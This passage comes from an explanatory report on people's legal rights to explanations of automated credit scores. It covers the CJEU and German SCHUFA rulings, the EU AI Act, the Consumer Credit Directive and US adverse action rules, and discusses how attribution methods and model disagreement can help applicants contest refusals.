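The Court's most practical suggestion, in paragraph 62, is that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for a bureau to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For the applicant with ratings of 80 and 10, the bureau could say that an address with a rating of 20 would have brought the average to 50 and avoided the recommendation to refuse. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. The Court offered it as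 one possibility for profiling of this kind and did not make it compulsory.

The Court also dealt with the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal. One possible reason is that Dun & Bradstreet calculated one profile for the phone operator and sent CK a different one. In that case, she has a right to see the profile the operator received. If the two results differ, the company must also explain the difference, including the procedure that led to the unfavourable one. Even a completely accurate explanation of the favourable score would be of little use to CK, because the operator did not rely on that score.

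### Trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet these conditions. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a business or trade secret.

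The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. The right to data protection is not absolute and may have to give way to other rights, but recital 63 specifies that the outcome should not be "a refusal to provide all information". A national parliament cannot decide the outcome in advance, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

If the bureau believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the bureau, then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see, which could be everything, a part, or nothing beyond a general explanation. The staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so a bureau can submit its formula without making it public.

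The conflict is smaller than bureaus have suggested, because the Court does not regard a formula as a good explanation. The invented bureau could tell the applicant that a better-rated address would have changed the result and still keep its rating tables secret. Verifying the explanation is harder. The expert had asked for the formula and other people's scores to do this, and a bureau has the strongest grounds to withhold those items. CK may therefore have to trust an authority or a judge to check the explanation. The Court did not specify how much weight a trade secret should have against a person's interest in the explanation, so courts in different countries could reach different results for the same model.

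Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with it.

### The German judgments of October 2026

Trade secrecy had long protected SCHUFA. In 2014, before the GDPR, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided that the bureau did not have to disclose its formula or the weights in it. According to a conference talk by Blasek (2025), people could still expect to receive much general information, their scores, and a rough account of the method, such as the fact that SCHUFA used logistic regression. They did not learn which facts about them had entered the calculation or how much each had counted.

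Four people who had received SCHUFA's letters in 2023 sued for more information. The letters listed every score that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, credit use and the length of the credit history. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant's letter, in which the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent for enquiries by the same bank. The letter gave no reason for the differences, so he could not tell whether they reflected new entries in his file or different scoring formulas.

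The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation of the scores. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it had weighted the data. SCHUFA appealed in all four cases, and the Federal Court of Justice decided them together on 21 October 2026.

SCHUFA won. The Federal Court set aside the four Dresden judgments wherever they had gone against the company, a result that the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). But the written reasons contain a good deal that helps the claimants. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, summarises them as follows:

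| Question | Answer of the Federal Court |
|---|---|
| When must SCHUFA explain a score? | When the score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with the person |
| What must it explain? | How it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another |
| Can it rely on trade secrecy? | Not through a general claim that the method is secret |
| Does the right cover the "base score"? | Doubtful |

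The Federal Court also addressed the problem of proof that the CJEU had left open. According to the court, if SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank refuses the contract shortly afterwards, courts should presume that the score was the cause. Hubrig regards this presumption as the progressive part of the judgments. The Federal Court named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much evidence from consumers.

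The presumption will sometimes be wrong. For example, a bank may have refused a loan because of a low salary, which is not among the types of data the judgments list. But the bank, not the applicant, has the records that could show this, so it is reasonable to start from the applicant's version.

The base score is a percentage that SCHUFA calculates for consumers who ask about their own data. The claimant in Pfitzer's account had a base score of 20.22 percent. Since SCHUFA does not calculate this score for banks, it is hard to see how it could have decided a contract, and the Federal Court questioned whether Article 15(1)(h) applies to it at all. That doubt follows from the article's wording, but it means that SCHUFA may not have to explain the score that people can see most easily. CK's case had already shown that a person can receive a favourable score while the company has an unfavourable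 one.

Hubrig's main criticism is that people have a right to the detailed explanation only after they have been refused. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA rates them before applying for a flat has no such right. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right of democratic control into a means of limiting damage afterwards. The GDPR partly supports this criticism. Under recital 63, people should be able to verify that the processing of their data is lawful, and Article 15(1)(h) requires information "at least" where there is an automated decision, which does not exclude a wider duty. But the CJEU tied the explanation mainly to the right to contest a decision, and someone who has not applied for anything has no decision to contest.

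The four cases now return to the court in Dresden, which must examine each score separately and establish whether the decision about a contract depended on it. The court must also decide who pays for the appeals. The claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the Federal Court found too vague. Until the Dresden court rules, nobody knows how much detail about ratings and weights SCHUFA will have to provide.

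### Analysis: what kind of explanation would satisfy the courts?

Neither court used the terms "global", "cohort" or "local" or judged any attribution method, so matching their requirements to these terms is this report's analysis, not a statement of the law.

| Requirement | Closest kind of explanation | Would SHAP values be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure and principles actually applied (CJEU) | Global for the mechanism, local for the result | No, they concern only the result |
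| Which personal data the bureau used (CJEU) | Local | Only if they give zero to data the model ignores |
| How different data would have changed the result (CJEU, as a suggestion) | Local, as a counterfactual | No |
| How SCHUFA rated each type of data (Federal Court) | Local | No, they merge the rating with the weight |
| How it weighed the ratings (Federal Court) | Global if the weights are the same for everyone | No, for the same reason |

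The CJEU requires an explanation of the individual result, so a global explanation alone would not be enough. A purely local one would probably also be insufficient, because it would leave out the mechanism.

Suppose a bureau combines three ratings from 0 to 100, giving payment defaults a weight of 0.5, recent credit activity 0.3 and the length of the credit history 0.2. A refused applicant has ratings of 90, 20 and 40, for a score of 59. The bank requires 65. Payment defaults have the largest weight, but the applicant's rating for them is excellent. The applicant needs both the weights and the ratings to see that recent credit activity is the main problem, and that a rating of 40 for it would have brought the score to 65.

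SHAP values would identify the same problem but wouldn't give the applicant the information to make that calculation. Compared with a reference person whose ratings are 80, 70 and 60, the applicant gets +5 for defaults, −15 for credit activity and −4 for credit history. The −15 comes from a rating 50 points below the reference person's and a weight of 0.3, but a rating 30 points below and a weight of 0.5 would give the same value. A bureau that disclosed only the SHAP values would therefore not have explained how it rated the data or how it weighted the ratings.

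Even the ratings and weights may leave out information the applicant needs. A rating of 20 for credit activity does not show which entries produced it. If the duty to explain "how" SCHUFA rated each type of data covers only the resulting number, an applicant with an incorrect entry for a credit card application may not realise that it lowered the score. If the duty also covers the rule behind the number, SCHUFA would have to disclose something close to the intervals on the Austrian expert's list. The Dresden court may have to choose between these readings.

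The Federal Court's requirement suits models that have fixed weights. Logistic regression normally has them, but they apply to the log-odds of repayment, a transformed version of the probability. The same improvement in a rating might therefore raise one person's probability of repaying from 50 to 73 percent and another's from 90 to 96 percent, so a bureau would have to say which scale its weights refer to. In a model with interactions, a factor may have no single weight. In the invented lender's model, for example, the deduction for high debt depends on income.

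The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the model. The explanation in the harbour district example named an address that the model did not use, so it should fail the CJEU's test, however consistently it reproduced the decisions. For the same reason, a bureau that uses SHAP to meet its duties would be safer with independent than with conditional filling. Neither court set a standard for stability or said whom a bureau should compare the applicant with, so bureaus keep much of the freedom that Bordt and colleagues criticised.

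Neither ruling requires a cohort explanation. That is a notable gap for SCHUFA, which calculates scores by matching a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past. Applicants who learn their own ratings and weights still cannot tell whether their group repays better than its scores imply, as the Federal Reserve found recent immigrants in the United States did. Article 15 gives them access only to their own data. A bureau could hardly withhold averages for a large group to protect other people's data, since they would usually not identify anyone, but it could still argue that they reveal a trade secret.

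The bureau also has to explain the model that produced the disputed score. The German claimants' letters date from 2023, and Hubrig reports that SCHUFA has been moving to a new twelve-criteria score since spring 2026. Explaining the new score would not tell the claimants which procedure SCHUFA applied to them in 2023. For that, SCHUFA needs the old formula and the data it held on the day of each enquiry. The new score may be easier to explain, though vzbv has already collected complaints about its transparency. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026.

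## Duties to give reasons in EU and US law

The GDPR right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender may fall outside it if an employee genuinely weighs the score against other evidence. The lender may still have to give reasons under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, or the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B.

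Suppose the applicant with low income, a long credit history and high debt asks the invented lender for a small personal loan in December 2026. The model gives 30 points, and the lender normally requires 50. A loan officer reads the score and a payslip and refuses the loan. The three laws would treat this refusal as follows:

| | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | ECOA and Regulation B |
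|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The organisation using the AI system, here the lender | The lender | The lender |
| What triggers it | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, followed by a request | A refusal or other adverse action, automated or not |
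| What it must contain | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The specific principal reasons |
| What the applicant can do next | Complain to a supervisory authority | State their view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision | Sue if the notice is missing or inadequate |

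### The AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, even if another company built it. A loan officer's involvement does not remove this duty, because the article covers any decision based on the system's output.

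Explaining the score would meet only part of this duty. The lender also has to describe the system's role, for example whether the officer was free to approve someone with 30 points. If the officer refused mainly because the payslip showed a temporary job, that is a main element of the decision, and no attribution method applied to the model could reveal it. The lender therefore needs a record of the officer's reasons as well as an explanation of the score.

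The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs. A points formula that an employee wrote by hand may therefore fall outside Article 86, while a model trained on past loans is more likely to be covered, even if each applicant would get the same score from both.

Article 86 also does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, and it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that this second limit leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive. That is persuasive for the refused personal loan, but "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 can still cover cases the directive leaves out. The directive does not cover a self-employed baker's application for a business loan, because the baker is not acting as a consumer.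 CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, had not applied for credit as the directive defines it, because customers pay for such a service month by month. If an employee had made the final decision in either case, the GDPR right might not apply, and Article 86 could be the only one of the EU rights left.

Amendments from 2026 make it uncertain whether Article 86 can be used yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which reproduces the provision, gives its start date as 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses. However, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the face of it, it has applied since August.

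A lender could reply that no credit model is formally high-risk until December 2027, when the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter III start to apply. It could also cite the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was in use before that date, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts every private lender's existing credit model, and the exemption could last for years if the lender keeps the design. It is unclear whether routine retraining would end the exemption, although retraining can change the reasons for a refusal.

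The applicant's best answer is to point to the purpose of the delay. The regulation's recitals justify the delay on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were late, and describe the grace period as time for providers, the companies that develop AI systems. A lender does not need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused a loan. But the wording of Article 111(2) favours the lender, and until a court decides, someone refused in December 2026 cannot be sure that Article 86 applies.

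The delay also postpones the requirement that providers give deployers information to help them interpret a system's output. If Article 86 already applies, a lender that bought its model may have to give applicants an explanation a year before the seller has to give the lender the information needed to produce one.

Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision. They can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Each member state sets its own penalties. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the think tank Future of Privacy Forum published after the amendments, several member states had not yet appointed authorities for some systems.

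### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which explanation methods suit each part of the Act. They chose ten methods that appear in at least 10 of 30 survey papers. The lawyer among them then worked out which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, they decided that an explanation must:

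- concern one decision and follow it
- name only features that influenced the output, and omit none that did
- stay much the same when the input barely changes
- be short

They counted resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement, with half the usual weight.

The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT supplied initial estimates, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. To calculate a compliance score, they divided the ratings by 5, averaged them within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and then averaged the groups. SHAP's ratings of 5 and 5 for faithfulness give 1.0, its ratings of 4 and 4 for robustness give 0.8, and its rating of 3 for brevity gives 0.6, so its overall score is 0.80. Their formula and ratings give these results for Article 86:

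| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the instructions that providers must give deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). Partial dependence plots scored fairly well on both, but Sovrano and colleagues ruled them out for Article 86 because the plots describe the whole population rather than a single decision.

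SHAP's lead depends on two generous ratings. The researchers gave LIME, Anchors and DiCE the lowest rating for stability because their results vary between runs, but gave SHAP a 4. SHAP's main reasons also often changed when Hwang and colleagues reran it, so its rating should probably be lower. Its 5 for never omitting a relevant feature also seems too high, because in some models SHAP gives zero to the only feature whose change would alter the output. With a 2 for stability and a 3 for omissions, SHAP's overall score would be 0.64, below the next three methods in the table.

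Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 to test the scores' sensitivity, and the ranking did not change. They did not test the ratings this way. The scale is also more lenient than it looks, because a method that completely lacks a property still gets a 1, which contributes 0.2. Counting a 1 as zero would reduce LIME's score from 0.40 to 0.25.

The researchers stress that a high score does not prove compliance, and describe the scores as a guide for choosing promising methods. The framework rates only what the methods reveal about the model, so a lender that used the top-scoring method for the refused loan would still have to explain separately what the loan officer did with the model's output.

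### The Consumer Credit Directive

The refused applicant is more likely to have a right under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). It has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Because it is a directive, applicants rely on the national laws that implement it. If their country is late passing one, they generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private lender.

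The directive's right to an explanation is much easier to trigger than the GDPR's. Górski points out that automated processing only has to be "involved" in assessing creditworthiness. At the bank that refuses 60 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the GDPR right may depend on whether the score was decisive in each case. Under the directive, all 60 can ask for an explanation because the bank used the score to assess them.

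Article 18(8) describes the right as one to human intervention. According to Guillem Izquierdo's *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, this consists of a clear and comprehensible explanation, the chance to express a point of view, and a review of the assessment and its outcome. The review makes the directive the most useful of the three laws to someone whose file contains a mistake, although the lender carries out the review and may refuse the loan again.

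Article 18(8) of the directive puts the duty to explain a score on the bank, whereas under *SCHUFA* a credit bureau must explain a score that was decisive. A bank that buys scores will therefore need a contract that requires the bureau to supply enough information to explain them, and the bureau may object that this would expose its trade secrets. If the score was decisive, the applicant can ask both the bank and the bureau for an explanation and compare their answers.

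The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Górski notes that this leaves open what an explanation of the "logic" must contain. It could be a bare statement that the lender used AI, a list of the data it used, the general or individual effect of each factor, or a full set of formulas. Because the wording resembles that of the GDPR, Górski uses the GDPR to interpret it. On that approach, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would rule out both the bare statement and the formulas.

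The GDPR provision does not mention risks. If a duty to explain "risks" covers the risk that the model misjudges the applicant, it could require something close to a cohort explanation. For example, a lender that knows its scores are less accurate for people with short credit files might have to tell an applicant with such a file. But "risks" could also mean only the general risks of automated processing, which a lender could describe in one standard paragraph for everybody.

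Górski argues for a broader reading, in which the lender must justify the decision as well as explain the model, and compares the lender to a court. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant rules and the reasoning that connects them, though nobody expects the judge to disclose the intuitions behind the judgment. Just as a judge cannot merely say that an expert witness decided the matter, a bank should not be able to answer merely that the scoring system produced a score of 30.

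Article 18(3) of the directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's financial and economic circumstances. If a model did deduct points for living in the harbour district, an accurate attribution could reveal the deduction, but only a justification would have to say why the district is relevant to repaying a loan. However, a lender could write a convincing justification for a refusal that the model produced for other reasons. The Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" guards against this, so a lender would be safest establishing what the model did before justifying it.

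A separate proposal, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, is a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which governs automated decisions. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states' governments appears to have removed this change. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes in a commentary that the European Parliament had yet to take a position and that the existing rules remain in force until the institutions agree. Even if the change were adopted, the refused applicant would keep the right under Article 18(8), because that right does not depend on Article 22.

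### Adverse action notices in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and a lender that has to state its reasons will find it harder to hide a prohibited one. The reasons may also help the applicant discover an error or learn what to improve.

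The duty arises when a lender takes adverse action, which includes refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer. It applies whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

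Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation adds several details:

- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered. If it relied on a scoring system, they must be factors that the system scored.
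- The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is not obvious, such as the age of a car.
- The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without the information that the period was too short.

These rules require a notice to give reasons the model used, but they require very little detail. A notice that cited the harbour district would be wrong if the model did not use addresses. One that listed only "income" and "debt" could be acceptable, although the refused applicant would not learn from it that changing either answer would have led to approval.

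The sample forms that accompany Regulation B include the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", which fits the invented lender's model better than a list of separate features. SHAP would not show the extra penalty for combining low income with high debt separately, because it splits that penalty between the two features. A lender that finds the interaction can name it as a reason. The instructions to the forms specifically rule out ticking the nearest reason if it does not describe what the lender's model used.

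An applicant who receives no notice or an inadequate one can sue for actual damages, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and legal costs. Regulators can also take action. Unlike the EU directive, ECOA does not entitle a refused applicant to have the lender review the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main US regulator of consumer lending, issued circulars about complex algorithms in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it said that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy the lender must be able to validate. In the second, it addressed lenders that choose a broad reason from a sample form when the real one is more specific. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance without changing the law, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty to give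 accurate and specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the two circulars remain in force.

### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders usually keep a list of standard reasons, each with a code, and select a few for every refusal. With a complex model, a lender can calculate an attribution for each feature, discard the features that helped the applicant, add up the remaining attributions for each reason, and report the reasons with the largest totals.

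Combining features can change the order of the reasons. Suppose income has an attribution of −9, and three features that record an applicant's use of credit cards have −4, −4 and −3. If the lender ranks the features separately, income comes first. If it combines the three card features into one reason, their total of −11 puts that reason ahead of income. Combining them makes sense because an applicant would see them as the same problem, but a lender that decides case by case whether to combine features could move an awkward reason down the list.

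The choice of reference applicant can also change the principal reason. The commentary on Regulation B accepts various ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system and describes two. A lender may compare the points an applicant received for each factor with the average for all applicants. Or it may compare them with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In this invented example, the applicant has 45 points and the pass mark is 60:

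| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Debt | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Credit history | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 25 | 62 | 17 |

The main reason is income if the lender compares the applicant with everyone, but debt if it compares them with people who only just passed. The commentary approves both methods. A notice with room for four reasons would list income and debt either way, but with twenty factors, the choice of method could determine which ones the notice lists.

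For a simple points system like this one, SHAP with independent filling gives exactly the same shortfalls. It reproduces the first comparison when the background data include all applicants, and the second when they include only applicants just above the pass mark. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. That test is harder to apply to a model with interactions, because a factor has no points of its own to compare.

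The invented lender with three yes-or-no questions has two profiles at or near its threshold. Comparing the applicant with one makes income the only reason for the refusal, while comparing them with the other makes debt the only reason. A lender that used a single profile would therefore leave out a reason that could have reversed the decision. With both profiles as background data, the attributions are −20 for income and −15 for debt, and the notice would name both. This is a reason to compare applicants with a group of people near the threshold, as the commentary's method does, rather than with one chosen profile. It also counts against the strong profile in the Wells Fargo researchers' illustration, which matches neither of the commentary's examples.

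In work first published in 2022, researchers at FinRegLab, a US non-profit, and Stanford University tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to refusals, although no tool was best at every task. This reliability is encouraging for adverse action notices, which need only a few features and no exact values. The results do not establish which features should come first, because two reliable tools can use different reference applicants.

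### What the lender should record

Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. Those records would not necessarily allow anyone to check how the lender arrived at the reasons. To make that possible, a lender would also have to keep:

- the version of the model, the threshold and the data it entered for the applicant
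- the reference applicants, and why it chose them over the alternatives
- the rules for combining features and turning them into standard reasons
- the result of rerunning the explanation, and of repeating it with another defensible reference group
- what the loan officer considered besides the score, and whether they could have approved the loan

The repeated explanations would help most in borderline cases. If income and debt swap ranks when the lender changes the reference group, the lender can name both in the notice. If a reason appears under one reference group but not another, as debt does in the three-question model, the lender can change the applicant's answer and see whether the decision changes. In that model, low debt would have led to approval, so leaving debt out of the notice would be hard to defend.

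The lender could base all three explanations on the same file, but should not send the same text under each law. A US notice can consist of two short reasons. An explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive must also describe how the automated assessment works and how it affected the decision, and one under Article 86 must explain the AI system's role in the lender's procedure.

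## Using an explanation to contest a decision

Suppose the refused applicant is sure that she would have repaid the loan. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that low debt would have led to approval, so she could pay off her debt and apply again. This is recourse, and by pursuing it she accepts the refusal as correct. If she is right that she would have repaid, she would be spending her savings to make up for the lender's mistake. If she contests the decision instead, she is claiming that it was wrong, and she needs evidence that would persuade the lender to reverse it.

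Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence someone could use to contest a decision. They judge lenders by the lenders' own standards because they expect applicants and lenders to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court. An applicant then has to prove only that the decision to refuse her departs from the lending policy, not that the policy is unjust.

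### Misjudging the person and misjudging her data

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent, and its model estimates 70 percent for this applicant. The refusal misjudges her if she would in fact have repaid. It misjudges her data if more than 80 percent of people with the same true data repay, because the lender's own threshold then calls for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively contestable" if it misjudges the person and "epistemically contestable" if it misjudges what her data warrant. A refusal can do either without the other:

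| People with her data who repay | Would she have repaid? | Misjudges her | Misjudges her data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90 of 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90 of 100 | No | No | Yes |

A lender that sets a threshold accepts the situation in the top row in advance. For every 100 applicants like her, it turns away 70 who would repay in order to avoid 30 defaults. In the bottom row, she has a valid complaint even though she would have defaulted, because nothing in her data indicated that she would.

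A rejected loan applicant cannot prove that she would have repaid, because nobody can observe whether she repays a loan that the lender never made. In practice, she has to either show that the lender misread her data or give the lender more data.

### What a surprising explanation proves

Many scholars expect explanations to help by exposing absurd decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues credit Selbst and Barocas (2018) with the most detailed version of this idea, in which people compare an explanation with their intuitions about how a sensible decision is made.

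Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data. The tree refused one applicant who had requested a loan of 1,344, but approved the application when the amount was raised to 1,382 with everything else unchanged. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning that a larger request helped people with similar data. The example is extreme because they chose the refused applicant who was closest to approval.

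The explanations conflict with two common intuitions. One is continuity, the expectation that nearly identical applicants get the same decision. The other is monotonicity, here the expectation that asking for more money never improves an applicant's chances.

If continuity holds in this case, the two applications deserve the same decision, and the tree got one of them wrong. But we cannot tell from the conflict whether it should have approved 1,344 or refused 1,382.

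Freiesleben and colleagues construct a model in which the refusal is right. Applicants differ in a single characteristic, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals their true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model estimates 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. Four applicants get these results:

| True chance of repaying (x) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
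|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

The refused applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the model would have approved an applicant at 0.26. The two are close and deserve the same decision, but the model's mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26, so a lender that corrected it would refuse both.

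In the same model, a strange LIME weight does not prove that a decision is wrong. The estimate falls as x rises around both 0.60 and 0.80, so LIME gives x a weight of −2 in both places. This contradicts monotonicity, because the true chance of repaying rises with x. But the decision is right at 0.60 and wrong at 0.80.

A weight with the wrong sign proves even less than a clash with continuity, because it shows only that some of the model's estimates nearby are wrong, and those errors may not change any decision. At 0.55, for example, the model's estimate of 0.90 is far too high, but approval is still correct. The proof also requires LIME's linear model to fit well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the feature's contribution to the linear model. If LIME samples x evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the contribution −2x has a variance of about 0.013. LIME's error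 here is zero, so the condition holds. If it didn't hold, the wrong sign could come from LIME rather than from the lender's model.

Anchors are short if-then rules that are enough to keep a model's decision the same in nearly all similar cases. People also justify decisions by giving reasons they consider sufficient, so an anchor can conflict with a reason that everybody accepts. Freiesleben and colleagues took an anchor from a smaller decision tree, which refused every applicant who wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months and had either of the two lowest checking account codes. They compared this anchor with an assumed rule that a savings code of at least 3 justifies approval for loans of more than 31 months. Ten applicants in the training data met both sets of conditions. If the savings rule is right, the tree wrongly refused all ten.

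Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of the nearby cases that meet the conditions of an anchor for refusal. If more than 5 percent of all nearby cases meet both those conditions and an accepted reason for approval, the model must have wrongly refused at least one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, proves only that the model made an error somewhere near the applicant.

That conclusion holds only if the applicant does not meet the accepted reason herself, as in their counterexample for anchors. If she does meet it, and the lender agrees that it is sufficient for approval, the refusal contradicts the lender's own rule and she has a case. But she can make that case from her data and the rule, without an anchor.

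All three results also assume that the intuition is correct. If it is wrong, the conflict is not evidence of an error. A lender can be right to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. An exceptionally high income may come from irregular self-employment, and large debts can outweigh a good salary.

Freiesleben and colleagues expect a counterfactual variant of Shapley values to be less useful than LIME for contesting a decision, although they do not prove a theorem about SHAP. They expect this because the variant relies on the model's outputs for cases far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same weakness to prove that very different models can share an attribution.

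### Equally good models that disagree

Retraining a model can change the decision as well as the reasons for it. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models disagree about the same person. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this disagreement as evidence a loan applicant can use to contest a decision, because the lender has no good reason to trust its own model over the others.

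Suppose the lender trains 20 models by the same process, and 12 would refuse the applicant while 8 would approve her. If approval is correct, 12 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 8 are wrong. Either way, at least 40 percent are wrong:

share of models that are wrong ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her data are accurate, this minimum, calculated over all the models the process could produce, is a lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn model misjudges what her data warrant. Estimates from a small number of models are too low on average. With five models, for instance, the figure can never exceed 40 percent, even if all the models the process could produce are evenly split.

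The bound describes how often the training process gets her case wrong, not the probability that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the 8 models that approve her are mistaken and the lender's model is right. The bound also cannot exceed 50 percent, so it can never show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right.

The bound also does not depend on which side has the majority. It is 10 percent whether 18 of the 20 models would approve the applicant or 18 would refuse her. Yet she has a much better argument if nearly all the equally good models would have approved her and the lender happened to use one that did not. The lender should therefore tell her how the models split as well as the bound.

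Agreement among the models is weak evidence that the refusal is correct, because they are all trained on the same records. The scores in the Federal Reserve's study underestimated the creditworthiness of recent immigrants with short credit files. If twenty models all made that error for an applicant, the bound would be zero.

The reason for the disagreement also matters. With a threshold of 80 percent, estimates of 79 and 81 would lead to different decisions, but both would make the applicant a borderline case. Estimates of 50 and 95 mean that the lender knows little about people like her, so further information would be more useful. In either case, a closer look by a loan officer seems more reasonable than simply approving her. If the lender approved everyone whom at least one of the 20 models accepted, it would lend to people well below its standard.

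The lender could also manipulate the result by picking comparison models that agree with its own. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing them at random from the plausible, accurate models, without regard to the applicant's data.

### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

An error in the applicant's file is a more direct ground for reversal. In the model with three yes-or-no questions, changing high debt to low debt reverses her refusal. Suppose the lender recorded high debt because it confused her file with that of someone with the same name. If she can prove this, she can show that the lender's own model approves her application when the debt entry is correct.

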